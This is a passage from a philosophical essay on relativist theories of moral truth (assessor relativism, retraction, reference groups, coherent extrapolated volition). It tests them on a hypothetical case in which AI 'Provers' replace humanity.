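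Under assessor relativism, Ada and the Prover differ from Andy and David because whoever assesses them applies one standard to both beliefs. The two beliefs cannot both be accurate by that standard. Each is accurate by its holder's standard and inaccurate by the other's. A neighbour who judges by welfare can be sure that one of them is wrong, but she might not know which, because she does not know how good the missing human lives would have been.

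Ada's belief can still be accurate as she assesses it while the Prover's is accurate as the Prover assesses it. Only a theory with one correct standard for everyone rules this out. The table compares the theories.

| How Ada and the Prover might disagree about R | Speaker relativism | Nonindexical contextualism | Assessor relativism | One correct standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither could adopt the other's preference without changing their own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
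| Neither could adopt the other's belief without giving up one of their own | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No assessor can find both beliefs accurate | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The two beliefs cannot both be accurate when each believer assesses their own | No | No | No | Yes |

MacFarlane thinks disputes about taste reach the third row but not the fourth. If the dispute over R is similar, Ada can say that the Prover's belief is inaccurate, not merely different from hers. She must also accept that the Prover can say the same about her belief, and that there is no neutral context from which to settle the matter. If she thinks the Prover is wrong even by the Prover's own standards, assessor relativism does not support her.

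### What an assertion commits a speaker to

The table of truth values for R does not explain what relative truth is. MacFarlane takes this point from Michael Dummett, who compared truth to winning at chess. Someone who learned which positions count as wins, but not that players try to reach them, would not understand what winning is. Similarly, to understand relative truth, we need to know what speakers are supposed to do with claims that are true from one context and false from another.

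If truth depends on an assessor, the rule that people may assert only what is true has to specify which one. If a claim need only be true for some possible assessor, people may assert almost anything. If it must be true for every possible assessor, Ada may not assert R, because a Prover could assess it. MacFarlane therefore chooses the speaker's own context at the time of speaking, so Ada may assert R if it is true by her standard when she speaks, as it is here.

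This choice seems to make the other assessors irrelevant. When Ada decides whether to assert R, she is both user and assessor. Nonindexical contextualism and assessor relativism give the same answer in the rows where one person fills both roles. MacFarlane counts Gareth Evans among the philosophers who concluded from this that talk of relative truth is incoherent.

MacFarlane replies that assertion comes with a second rule. A speaker in context c2 must retract an assertion she made in c1 if its content is not true as used in c1 and assessed from c2. Once she retracts it, she no longer has to defend it against challenges, and other people may no longer rely on her word for it. A retraction responds to an earlier speech act, so it involves two contexts, and the assessor's context makes a practical difference here.

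MacFarlane's example is Joey, who loves fish sticks at ten and says they are tasty. At twenty he no longer likes them. According to assessor relativism, he must take back what he said. According to nonindexical contextualism, he should now say that fish sticks are not tasty, but he need not take back his earlier assertion, because it was accurate by the taste he had when he made it.

Philip Percival found this kind of demand puzzling, because he could not see how anyone could have the right to make a speaker withdraw a remark if the speaker had done everything the language required. MacFarlane points out that we often withdraw remarks we were entitled to make. Suppose you say, on good evidence, that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch. Aunt Sally then calls to say that he has broken his leg, so you take the remark back, and nobody blames you for having made it. The example shows that retracting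 does not mean admitting fault. But you retract in this case because you have learned something that bears on whether Uncle Jack is coming, whereas Joey has learned nothing new about the flavour fish sticks had when he praised them. MacFarlane concedes that this may be odd.

Another objection starts from Timothy Williamson's view that people should assert only what they know. Knowledge requires truth, so it may seem that nobody can know a claim whose truth is relative, and that Ada should therefore never assert R. MacFarlane answers that the objection assumes "knows" does not depend on the assessor. If the truth of R varies with the assessor, so does the truth of "Ada knows that the replacement is bad".

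This answer also explains a pair of reports that were a problem for speaker relativists. Ada will say that the Prover believes the replacement is not bad, but she will not say that it knows this. The belief is false as she assesses it, so it cannot be knowledge. Weatherson's comparison with other context-dependent words is still an objection to assessor relativism.

### If Ada's values change

Suppose that in 2056 Ada has changed her standard for judging futures from human survival to knowledge. She has learned nothing new about the Provers or about humanity's prospects. What should she do about her assertion of R?

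- **Speaker relativism:** Her old claim was about the length of human history, and it is still true. She would no longer call the replacement "bad", but she has nothing to take back.
- **Nonindexical contextualism:** She should now say that R is false. Her assertion in 2026 was accurate by the standard she had then, so she need not retract it.
- **Assessor relativism:** R is false by her present standard, so she must retract it.

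If officials had relied on her word when they banned work on the Provers, they could no longer cite her in support once she retracted R. They would not have to lift the ban, because they can assess R by their own standards. Under the rule, she would have to retract R whether her values changed because an argument persuaded her or because someone secretly drugged her. If her old values returned, she could assert R again.

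People who change their moral views often take back what they used to say, which is evidence for assessor relativism over the other two theories. But they tend to go further than Joey. A man who once defended slavery and now condemns it will probably say that he was mistaken all along and should have known better, even though his earlier assertions may have been proper under MacFarlane's rules. An assessor relativist can reply that the man now condemns his former opinions by his new standard. A moral realist, who believes in one correct standard, can explain this more simply by saying that the man was wrong and has found out. Retraction therefore does not favour assessor relativism over moral realism.

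The rule also has little effect on Ada and the Prover. People can retract only their own assertions. Ada is dead by 2300, and the Prover never asserted R, so neither has to take anything back because of the other's standard. MacFarlane mentions another rule that would apply between them, which permits people to reject someone else's assertion if it is untrue from the rejecter's context. He does not object to this rule, but he does not rely on it, because he thinks it is clearer that people retract assertions than that they perform a separate act of rejecting them.

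The rule doesn't apply to private thoughts either. MacFarlane illustrates this with two admirers of Viola walking around a garden. Alberto plants flags declaring her the loveliest woman on earth, while Bernardo carries a single flag with the same message. When both fall for Cynthia instead, Bernardo only has to repaint his flag, but Alberto has to go back and collect all of his. Assertions are like Alberto's flags, while beliefs are like Bernardo's, because someone who changes her mind stops believing the old claim and has nothing further to undo. If the Provers had beliefs but never asserted anything, nothing they did would show whether assessor relativism or nonindexical contextualism was true of them.

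### "Ought" and moral standards

MacFarlane defends assessor relativism about "ought", but his argument concerns differences in information. In his example, a man at the races thinks, based on his evidence, that he ought to bet on Blue Blazer. Someone who knows the race is fixed tells him he ought to bet on Exploder. They seem to be giving different answers to the same question. If "ought" always referred to the speaker's own evidence, both could be right and they would not be disagreeing.

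Saying that "ought" refers to all the facts, known and unknown, does not help. Suppose you buy three rubber ducks for a child and then learn that one in a hundred from that factory leaks poison. You ought to throw away all three. But someone who knew all the facts would tell you to throw away only the poisonous ones, and there are probably none among your three. MacFarlane concludes that the relevant information is whatever is available in the context of assessment. So when the man at the races learns about the fix, he should take back his remark that he ought to bet on Blue Blazer.

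The engineers who might build the Provers could have excellent evidence that their system is harmless, and say that they ought to switch it on. Later evidence might show that the system will become the Provers. Someone who has that evidence and wants humanity to survive can then say that the engineers ought not to have switched it on, while accepting that they had good grounds for what they said. This can happen even if the engineers want humanity to survive too.

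Ada and the Prover are in the opposite position, because they have the same information but rank the outcomes differently. MacFarlane's account of "ought" assumes a ranking of acts in light of a body of information. He leaves the ranking to moral theories, and expects consequentialists and their opponents to supply different ones. His argument does not show that two rankings could both be correct. He says that a relativist account of moral words would follow if all evaluative words turned out to be assessment-sensitive, but that he does not know whether they are.

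Max Kölbel applies a theory of this kind to morality. In his example, which Dreier discusses, Kant asserts that it is wrong to punish an innocent person to prevent great public harm, and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart denies it. Kölbel holds that both are judging the same claim, which is true relative to Kant's perspective and false relative to Smart's. He also holds that people ought not to believe claims that are untrue relative to their own perspective, so Kant cannot accept what Smart says without changing his mind. Andy Egan, who is sometimes mentioned alongside Kölbel, uses examples about colours, tastes and what might be the case, and Dreier thinks Egan does not endorse the view for morality.

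Kölbel describes such disputes as faultless disagreements, in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither is mistaken. MacFarlane warns that this phrase is ambiguous. An assessor relativist can say that Ada and the Prover both follow the rules for belief and assertion, but no assessor can say that both beliefs are accurate. He also points out that Kölbel's theory is hard to distinguish from nonindexical contextualism because Kölbel states no rule about retraction.

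Ragnar Francén, whom Dreier quotes, objects that Kölbel has not explained why Kant and Smart disagree at all. They might agree that the punishment is wrong from Kant's perspective and not wrong from Smart's. Each would then be saying whether the punishment is wrong from his own perspective, much as speaker relativists claim.

### Dreier's argument from equivalent objects

Dreier has a more general reason to doubt that shared content can restore disagreement. He argues that speaker relativists and assessor relativists assign essentially the same mathematical object to a moral sentence and only name it differently.

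A small model of R shows how this works. In world w1, the Provers prove more theorems than humans would have proved, and in world w2 they prove fewer. In both worlds, humanity would have lasted longer without them. R is then true by the standard of human survival (H) in both worlds, and by the standard of knowledge (K) only in w2. We can write this down in two ways:

- As a set of pairs: {(w1, H), (w2, H), (w2, K)}
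- As a function from standards to sets of worlds: H ↦ {w1, w2}, K ↦ {w2}

Anyone who has the function can work out the set of pairs, and vice versa. A speaker relativist treats the function as the character of R, the rule that yields a content once a speaker supplies a standard. An assessor relativist treats the set of pairs as the content itself. Dreier finds the same structure in Allan Gibbard's version of expressivism, which replaces the standard with a complete plan for every possible situation. If the three objects are equivalent, calling one of them a "content" isn't enough to turn a difference between two people into a disagreement.

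Dreier tests this with the word "nearby". Egan, in Canberra, thinks Sydney is nearby, and someone in Boston thinks it is not. We could treat "Sydney is nearby" as a single claim that is true in some places and false in others, and judge everyone's beliefs about it from our own location. No assessor would then find both beliefs accurate, so the two would count as disagreeing, although they obviously don't.

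A relativist can answer that nobody uses "nearby" in this way, and MacFarlane's retraction rule makes the answer more precise. A traveller who said in Canberra that Sydney was nearby does not take it back after landing in Boston. If Ada would take back R after her values changed, "bad" and "nearby" differ in practice, and the formal model fits only "bad".

Dreier expects an answer based on practice and offers a second example against it. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane borrowed Robert Brandom's idea that people who assert something commit themselves to defending it. Others may challenge an assertion if they have good grounds for thinking it inaccurate from their own context, and the speaker answers successfully by showing that it is accurate from hers. If Ada and the Prover could meet, the Prover might challenge R by counting theorems, Ada might reply by pointing to the lost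 centuries of human history, and each would be right to think they had won.

Dreier invents a similar game with the sentence "It is throbby in here", which people may assert when they have a headache. A listener without a headache challenges the remark, and the speaker defends it by holding his head and reaching for ibuprofen. Both have followed the rules, but the only difference between them is that one has a headache. Dreier published this example before MacFarlane's book appeared, but adding a retraction rule would not help. Even if speakers had to take back the remark once their headache passed, they still would not be disagreeing with anyone.

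MacFarlane suggested that people argue over what is "funny" because the discomfort of controversy pushes them towards a shared sense of humour. Dreier thinks this explanation is backwards, because learning that you have a different attitude will make me feel challenged only if I already see your attitude as disagreeing with mine.

The suggestion may still explain why humans argue about values and not about headaches, but Ada and the Prover have nothing to coordinate. Assessor relativism gives a precise sense in which each can call the other's belief inaccurate. It does not explain why their difference over R should count as a disagreement when a difference in headaches does not.

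## Is a future bad if no human is left to assess it?

According to assessor relativism, the truth of R depends on who is assessing it. This seems to support the comforting conclusion that if no human is left to assess R in 2300, the replacement may not be bad once it is over. Speaker relativists can easily resist this argument because they hold that Ada's standard became part of her claim when she spoke. Assessor relativists leave the standard out of the claim, so they need a different reply.

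### Judging a world from outside it

Under the assessor relativist's rule, Ada's context of use determines which world we are assessing, and the assessor supplies only the standard. When Ada assesses her own claim R in 2026, she applies the standard of human survival to what happens by 2300. Nobody in 2300 has to hold that standard, so R is true as she assesses it.

MacFarlane makes the same point about food. On his theory, the sentence "If no sentient beings had ever existed, nothing would be tasty" is false, though it may sound right to someone who thinks tastiness depends on our reactions. When we imagine a world without tasters, we still use our own taste to judge the flavours that things have there. Likewise, "Licorice will still be tasty in fifty years" does not imply that anyone will be alive then.

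Some relativist theories do support the comforting argument. In the theories of the linguists Peter Lasersohn and Tamina Stephenson, truth depends on a judge, so licorice is tasty at a given time if the judge likes it then. If "bad" worked like this, the replacement would be bad in 2300 only if Ada were still alive to disapprove of it. MacFarlane objects that such theories allow a person who has eaten too much licorice to say that it was tasty last year and isn't now, even though its flavour hasn't changed. That sounds odd, whereas "it was tasty to me last year" sounds fine.

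Animal pain is a clearer case than the taste of licorice in a world without tasters. Suppose a dinosaur broke its leg and died slowly 70 million years ago, long before anyone had a moral standard. Someone today who judges by welfare can truly say that its suffering was bad. If an outcome could be bad only when someone was there to judge it, the dinosaur's suffering would not have been bad, and few people would accept that.

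The comparison is limited because the dinosaur's pain was bad for the dinosaur, while the Provers feel nothing. Someone who thinks that nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone could condemn the dinosaur's suffering but reject R in the basic case. But that principle is part of a moral standard, and Ada's standard does not include it. A person who rejects R on this principle does so because the Provers' world has no victims, not because it has no judges.

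### Judging it from inside

We can also ask whether R is true as assessed from within the future without humans. The answer depends on what is there.

| What exists in the future | R as Ada assesses it in 2026 | R as assessed from that future |
|---|---|---|
| Provers who hold the standard of knowledge | True | False |
| Provers with goals but nothing like a moral standard | True | No truth value |
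| No minds at all | True | No truth value |

In the first row, R is false because the future contains judges whose standard differs from Ada's. The comforting argument reaches the same conclusion, but it relies on the premise that nobody is left to judge.

For the second row, suppose that the Provers pursue theorems as a chess program pursues checkmate, without ever judging anything right or wrong. Moruzzi and Wright (2009), in *Trumping assessments and the aristotelian future*, describe a similar gap with wine. A philosopher who believes that truth about wine is relative to taste might be unable to taste wine, and her situation would then supply no standard for deciding whether one wine is better than another. Likewise, these Provers would supply no moral standard for deciding whether R is true.

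An assessor who is indifferent still has a standard. MacFarlane says that if you know a flavour and neither like nor dislike it, your taste is neutral about it. "This is tasty" is then false as you assess it. Similarly, R would be false as assessed by a Prover whose moral standard ranked the two futures equally, because neither future would be worse by that standard.

The line between goals and standards is hard to draw. MacFarlane uses "standard" loosely for anything that determines a scale, as the metal cylinder in Sèvres once did for the kilogram, and he doesn't require someone with a taste to have any principles. If a moral standard needs no more than this, the chess-like Provers have one, and R is false as they assess it. But they have none if a moral standard must also guide praise, blame or guilt.

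A relativist might try to fill the gap by considering every moral standard at once. MacFarlane allows this method for parameters that a context does not determine, such as the values of variables in logic, though he does not propose it for standards. R would then be true for these Provers only if it were true by every standard, and it is false by the standard of knowledge. The claim that the replacement is not bad would fail the same test, because it is false by the standard of human survival. The method therefore doesn't support the comforting argument.

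### What a context of assessment requires

The last row of the table describes the world after the final Prover shuts down in 2400. Whether this world contains any contexts of assessment depends on what such a context must include.

In an early draft, *Three Grades of Truth Relativity* (2003), MacFarlane treated contexts of assessment as concrete episodes in which someone makes an assessment, so a world without minds contains none. By 2014 he required only a possible situation in which someone might assess what a speaker said. He suggested representing this situation as a possible world with a marked time and a marked agent or place. A crater on the dead Earth could be the marked place, but his rule for words like "beautiful" uses the standard of the context's agent, and a crater has no standard.

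Kaplan makes a similar distinction about contexts of use. He thinks the agent of a context must be at the context's place at the context's time, but he does not require this of the circumstances in which we evaluate a claim. He also noticed that a language without words like "I" and "now" still needs a context to determine which world counts as the actual one. A context with no speaker could determine the actual world, but for an assessor relativist it could not determine whether R is true, because that also depends on a standard.

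We could imagine a visitor arriving in 2400. R would be true as assessed by a visitor who valued human survival and false as assessed by one who valued theorems. The empty world does not determine which visitor to imagine. The visitor also need not be in that world, because an assessor in another possible world can judge what Ada said about her own world.

A logician can judge the future by a given standard without imagining a visitor, whether or not anyone holds that standard. The verdict for each standard is the same as the visitor's, and it is as true in 2400 as in 2026. But these verdicts don't establish which standard to use, so they don't support the claim that the replacement will not be bad.

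Much of the comforting argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in "true". Ada can accept that R is not true as assessed from 2400, because nobody then can assess it. But in everyday English, saying that R is not true means that the replacement is not bad. MacFarlane distinguishes these two uses of "true", so Ada can accept the technical claim without accepting the everyday one. The technical claim also offers no comfort, because "the replacement is not bad" isn't true as assessed from 2400 either.

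### Predictions and later assessors

On one subject, the open future, MacFarlane thinks a later standpoint does change the truth of what someone said earlier. Suppose Jake says that it will be sunny tomorrow, and someone proves to him that tomorrow's weather is still objectively open. The proof seems to show that his assertion is not accurate. If the next day is sunny, the proof still holds, but it no longer seems to count against what Jake said.

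To explain this, MacFarlane lets the assessor's context determine which possible histories matter. W(c) is the set of histories still open at context c. If W(c2) is a proper subset of W(c1), a prediction made at c1 and assessed from c2 is true if and only if it is true in every history in W(c2). Otherwise, it is true if and only if it is true in every history in W(c1).

Suppose it is objectively open in 2026 whether anyone will build the Provers, and Ada predicts that they will replace humanity. Neither her prediction nor its denial is true as assessed in 2026. Her prediction is true as assessed by a Prover in 2300 if the Provers do replace humanity, and false as assessed by later generations of people if the engineers stop instead.

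MacFarlane accepts that, strictly speaking, nobody should assert a prediction whose outcome is still open. He thinks people who say they will arrive on the 9:30 train usually mean that they will unless there is a strike or an accident. Ada can assert R without such a qualification, because R is an evaluation of the replacement, not a prediction that it will happen.

His account of predictions is controversial. Besson and Hattiangadi (2022), in *Can truth relativism account for the indeterminacy of future contingents?*, argue that it fails to solve the problem even if we grant all his assumptions about metaphysics, meaning and assertion.

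Moruzzi and Wright raise a different difficulty for a package of views about the open future, rather than for MacFarlane in particular. Suppose someone predicts in 2007 that there will be peace in the Middle East in 2020, and there is. People in 2020 will say that the prediction was already true in 2007, although in 2007 it was correct to say that it was not yet true. Moruzzi and Wright say that the later context "trumps" the earlier one because it determines what people in 2020 should say about the truth of the prediction in 2007.

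Trumping makes it hard for relativists to give an example of their own theory, which would be a prediction that is untrue from an earlier time and true from a later one. Before the event, they can't know how it will turn out, and afterward they have to say that the prediction was true all along. Ada has no such difficulty with R, because she can say today that it is true by her standard and false by the Prover's.

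### Do the last assessors have the final word?

The analogy with predictions suggests an argument for giving special weight to the judgment of the last minds in history. They will judge the replacement after its outcome is settled. They may also have the best records, and nobody will come after them to correct their verdict.

Better information is a good reason to listen to them, just as the man at the races should listen to someone who knows about the fix. The Provers might correct Ada similarly. Suppose their archive showed that a plague would have killed every human by 2100 if the Provers had not cured it. Humans would then have lived longer with the Provers than without them, so by her own standard Ada should give up R.

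In the running case, however, Ada and the Prover agree about the facts and differ only in their standards. MacFarlane points out that bodies of information have a natural ranking, since one is better than another if it contains everything in the other and more. Likewise, the histories still open in 2300 are a subset of those open in 2026. Neither relation holds between the standard of knowledge and the standard of human survival, so the standard of knowledge is not better just because it comes later.

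Moruzzi and Wright think trumping is inappropriate where standards differ. In their example, two wine waiters, Paul and Barry, disagree about whether Sassicaia is better than Barolo. Sassicaia is better by Paul's taste, but that has no bearing on whether it is better by Barry's. Likewise, R is false by the Prover's standard, but that cannot make it false by Ada's.

Ada also cannot adopt the later verdict in advance. MacFarlane rejects a similar inference, that if people will be right tomorrow to call a prediction accurate, they would be right to call it accurate today. The inference assumes that accuracy does not depend on who is assessing, which assessor relativists deny.

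Moruzzi and Wright allow for one special context, perhaps God's, that trumps all the others. If the last assessors' context had that status, their standard would be correct for everybody, and relativism would be false. Theirs would also be a strange standard to choose. Suppose that in 2400, an hour before the last Prover shut down, a hardware fault made it value human survival above theorems. R would then be true for everyone, including the earlier Provers who had denied it.

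## Whose standard fixes the verdict?

Since the last minds in history do not settle the moral verdict, relativists still have to say whose standard does. "The speaker's" and "the assessor's" are incomplete answers, because the standard Ada applies to R could be her own, her society's, her species', or one that humans would reach with better information and more reflection. The people whose standard fixes a moral verdict are its reference group.

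The reference group does not have to be the group its standard favours. Ada's standard favours humans, but a Prover could adopt it, and a human could hold a standard that favours Provers. Asking whose standard counts is therefore different from asking whose interests count.

### The individual

Dreier takes the individual speaker as the reference group, so R is true when Ada says it. This keeps the link between moral judgment and motivation, since a standard that the people around Ada hold may not move her to act if she doesn't hold it herself.

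David Lewis held a related view, which he called "subjectivism with bells and whistles". As Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, Lewis thought that what a person correctly calls good or right depends on that person's attitudes. These attitudes need not be selfish. Lewis described our moral aims as egocentric, but Nolan notes that concern for one's family, country, or planet and its inhabitants is egocentric in this sense, as Ada's attachment to humanity would be.

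The main difficulty is that moral argument seems to aim at more than this. In his paper for Smith, Lewis and Johnston's symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith compares two disputes. We are fairly content to treat a disagreement over whether Turner was a better painter than Pollock as a difference in taste. But when people disagree over whether an act is morally worthwhile, we conclude that at least one of them is mistaken, and we expect them to give reasons. On the individualist view, if Ada and a neighbour have fundamentally different standards, their moral disagreement is like the one about painters. Each can explain their own view, but neither has a reason that the other must accept.

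### The culture or society

David Copp, Jesse Prinz and David Wong all connect moral truth with social life, though in different ways. Copp holds, roughly, that a moral code is justified relative to a society if it would be rational for the society to choose that code, given its needs. A society needs members, so a human society would probably choose a code that condemns its own replacement, in which case R would be true relative to that society. A society of Provers would also need members, but those members would be Provers rather than humans.

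Prinz holds that moral judgments rest on dispositions to feel emotions such as guilt and anger, and that culture largely shapes these dispositions. R could then be true for people raised to deplore the end of humanity and false for people raised to welcome successors. The Provers feel nothing, so on this theory they would make no moral judgments.

Wong thinks the function of moralities is to help people cooperate and to guide them towards worthwhile lives. Human nature limits which moralities can do this, but more than one can. Ada and Faggella might each hold an adequate morality, in which case neither verdict on R would be uniquely correct. The limits come from human nature, so we can infer little from them about which moralities would be adequate for Provers.

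A social standard explains why moral views come in clusters. Its main difficulty is that people belong to several groups. Suppose an engineer lives in a country where most people would hate to see humanity replaced, and works at a company where most of her colleagues look forward to it. R is true by her country's standard and false by her company's. If her surroundings determine which group's standard applies, she can truly assert R at home and truly deny it at work without changing her mind. If they don't, the theory needs another rule for ranking her groups.

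Societies can also be wrong by their own members' standards. If majority opinion determined which moral claims are true, an early opponent of slavery would have been wrong until enough people agreed with her. Copp can avoid this result because the code that best serves a society may not be the one its members now accept.

### The species

Choosing the whole species avoids the problem of ranking nations and companies, and it has some basis in psychology. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on how to design a safe superintelligence, Yudkowsky (2004) ridicules the idea of giving a machine ten fine moral principles. Such principles make sense to a human student because the student and teacher share an emotional psychology, though neither notices it. He imagines hundreds of human drives, most of which no list of principles would mention. The Provers share almost none of these drives.

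However, people who share the same drives can still hold different standards. Faggella presumably has the usual human emotions, and he still thinks humanity should step aside. Psychological unity gives Ada more to appeal to when she argues with him than with a Prover, but it does not ensure that either of them will change their mind.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends loyalty to the species without claiming that all humans rank outcomes alike. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets out Williams's argument in "The Human Prejudice". Williams denies that there is a cosmic point of view from which anything matters. Human beings are not important to the universe, but they matter more to us, and we can act on that without proving that we deserve it. Citing our language or culture would do little to prove it, because insects also have amazing capacities and we value ours largely because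 they are ours.

Some philosophers think that being a person is what matters, and they define a person by features such as sentience, rationality and moral agency. Williams asks why those features count and not others. If they count because they matter to us, then being human matters to us too. If they count because a world containing them is simply better, Williams suspects that this rests on a belief that the universe favours us. In a description of his lecture on the subject, quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he accused critics of trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

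Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are and who conclude that the universe would improve without us. Someone who values persons rather than humans might have to collaborate with them. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) recounts that, for Williams, the only question left is "Which side are you on?" He compares humans who resist the aliens to a people defending its cultural identity against a group that wants to dominate or absorb it.

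Williams's argument gives Ada a reason to oppose the replacement even if humans are no better than Provers. The reason is strongest in the variant, where there is an attack to resist. In the basic case, she could still count the end of humanity as a loss to a group she belongs to. But "which side are you on?" is a question about loyalty, and a person can answer it without settling whether R is true. Williams shows that someone may judge as a human being, but not that "bad" means bad by human standards.

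Williams's critics object to species loyalty itself. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that "it's a human being" is no better a reason than "he's one of my race", and that a racist could use race just as Williams uses humanity. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work. Racists who try to justify themselves usually invent differences, such as in intelligence, while people who give special weight to humans seldom feel they need a further reason. This is a fair reading of Williams, who admitted that the difference does not prove the attitude innocent. Savulescu's objection still applies to anyone who wants the species to have more authority than other loyalties.

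### Idealized humanity

People reason badly and lack information, so perhaps the standard that counts is the one they would hold if they reasoned better and knew more. In *Dispositional theories of value*, a 1989 paper, Lewis (1999) identifies values with whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions, so he immediately has to ask who "we" are.

On his account, a person who calls something a value makes the broadest claim she can maintain: that all humanity would be disposed to value it, or, failing that, that everyone now alive would, or that she and her listener would, or at least that she would. Ada could therefore begin by speaking for humanity. If Faggella still welcomed succession under ideal conditions, Ada could instead speak only for those who share her dispositions, the narrower "we" that López de Sa uses.

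On Lewis's theory, value depends on what we are like. He concedes that the theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

In a 1952 paper on ethical absolutism, Roderick Firth replaced the group with one imagined judge, the ideal observer. On his analysis, an act is right if this observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine them all vividly, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Normality matters here because a normal human who met the other conditions might mourn humanity, while a normal Prover might not. Firth meant his theory to be absolutist, but it gives a single verdict on R only if all such observers would react alike.

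Williams had another objection to the idea. He said an observer who took on all the suffering in the world would find it "an unendurable nightmare" and would want to annihilate the planet. Such an observer might well prefer the Provers, who never suffer. Savulescu and Peter Singer call this a straw man, because the observer Williams describes ignores everything except suffering. An observer who also took in human happiness could side with Ada.

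Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, again takes its standard from humanity as a whole. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and someone who wanted to help him would take account of that. Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence to do the same for humankind by working out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish we were, and had matured together. It would act on these wishes only where they agreed.

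The proposal describes what a machine should do and does not define "bad". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, identifies what is right, for a given speaker at a given time, with the extrapolated volition of that speaker's brain. His theory of meaning thus takes the idealized individual as the reference group, while his plan for a superintelligence takes everyone alive.

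Idealized humanity's conclusion about R may depend on how humanity ends. Arbital suggests that nearly all humans, once extrapolated, might want a machine not to turn them into paperclips, even if they never agreed about pizza toppings. Killing the last humans for their resources seems similar to the paperclip case. A peaceful end to humanity in 2300, long after everyone now alive has died, is harder to judge, and nobody can run the extrapolation to find out.

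Another risk is that better-informed people would value things we cannot understand. Yudkowsky supposes an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we could not understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. If those selves valued theorems, he would presumably advise preserving mathematics but not building the Provers. This caution also means that he doesn't let the idealized standard settle everything, because he trusts it less when people today could not follow the reasons behind it.

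### A hundred people

The verdict can depend on which group is chosen. In a hypothetical population of 100 people, 70 hold the standard of human survival and 30 hold the standard of knowledge, counting only theorems. They live in two towns. The larger has 60 people, 55 of whom hold the survival standard. The smaller has 40 people, 15 of whom hold it.

After long reflection, 25 people move from the survival standard to the knowledge standard, 20 in the larger town and 5 in the smaller. The survival standard now has 35 supporters in the larger town and 10 in the smaller, or 45 altogether.

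| Whose standard counts | R before reflection | R after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Each individual's | True for 70, false for 30 | True for 45, false for 55 |
| The majority in the larger town | True (55 to 5) | True (35 to 25) |
| The majority in the smaller town | False (15 to 25) | False (10 to 30) |
| The majority of all 100 | True (70 to 30) | False (45 to 55) |
| Everyone's, if they are unanimous | No verdict | No verdict |

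After people reflect, each town's verdict on R stays the same, but the whole group's verdict changes from true to false. For a woman in the smaller town who always holds the survival standard, R is true by her own standard but false by her town's.

If the idealized majority is what counts, R was already false before anybody reflected, and the 70 people who believed it were mistaken. But reflection has left the group more evenly divided than it was at the start, so "what people would think after reflection" gives a single answer only if we add a voting rule.

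The majority does not have to decide, either. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also wants to require less agreement to prevent a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. A world of Provers is a very narrow target, so the 45 people who still value human survival might be enough to block it even though 55 would favour it. Later in the same essay, he downgrades these rules to guesses about how a good society might run, partly because they could make his own first design too hard to change.

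### Egan's dilemma

In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Andy Egan (2012) turns this lack of agreement into a general problem for theories like Lewis's, on which a thing is valuable if it is disposed to produce a certain response in us. Defenders of these theories need to explain what to say if different people respond differently.

Defenders of the theory could insist that something is a value only if everybody responds favourably to it. The hundred people in the example do not all respond favourably to human survival or to theorems, so neither would be a value. If people differ this much about everything, nothing is valuable, and the theory becomes an error theory, on which every claim that something is valuable is false.

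Alternatively, they could let each group have its own values. Survival is then valuable-for-the-70 and theorems are valuable-for-the-30, but nothing is valuable without qualification. When one group says that survival is valuable and the other says it isn't, they are using the word "valuable" for different properties.

Egan avoids the problem by treating thoughts about value as thoughts about oneself, which philosophers call *de se* thoughts. He builds on Lewis's theory of belief, in which the object of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to herself. If Ada and a Prover both consider the thought "I am human", they are considering the same property, being human. Only Ada would be right to ascribe it to herself.

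Value works similarly on Egan's view. To judge that something is valuable is, roughly, to ascribe to oneself a disposition to respond to it in the relevant way. For R, the property would be something like being disposed to disvalue humanity's replacement by the Provers. Ada is correct to ascribe this property to herself, and the Prover is correct to refuse to. Values exist even though people do not converge, because a value does not have to move everyone. People also share a single subject matter, because they are all considering the same property.

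This deals with the dilemma as Egan states it, but people can share a subject matter without disagreeing, as Dreier's example of "nearby" showed. Egan would have to explain why thoughts about value differ in this respect from thoughts like "I am human". In *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law*, Marques tries to explain lasting conflicts over values without relativism about truth, by combining a dispositional account of value with a contextualist account of what people say.

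Egan's theory also makes the individual the reference group again, because each thinker consults her own dispositions. One could revise the theory so that Ada ascribes to herself membership of a community disposed to disvalue the replacement, but then the question of which community would arise again. *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?* (Egan 2021) compares four kinds of view that respond to the thought that people are each largely right about some subject despite thinking very different things about it. That thought is attractive for food but much less so for R, since Ada would have to grant that the Prover is largely right about what is valuable.

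### Giving the successors a say

All the groups so far consist of humans. If 1,000 Provers join the original hundred people, the majority against R is 1,030 to 70. If each new mind gets a vote, whoever can make the most minds can decide what is bad. The verdict also depends on whether the replacement happens. Replacing humanity would be bad if nobody builds the Provers, because only the humans would vote, but not if somebody does build them. Engineers deciding whether to build the Provers would therefore determine by their own choice whether building them is wrong.

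There is still a serious argument for including successors. Yudkowsky imagines advising terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them to distrust their present opinions and extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, not just their own side. He thinks they would give him the same advice, so he should follow it. Ada would want Provers who were writing such a program to include humans, so by the same reasoning she should be willing to include Provers.

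But the terrorists already exist and the Provers do not, so Ada can refuse to create a rival electorate without cheating anyone out of a vote. She could not give this reply if the Provers were already here, as in 2300.

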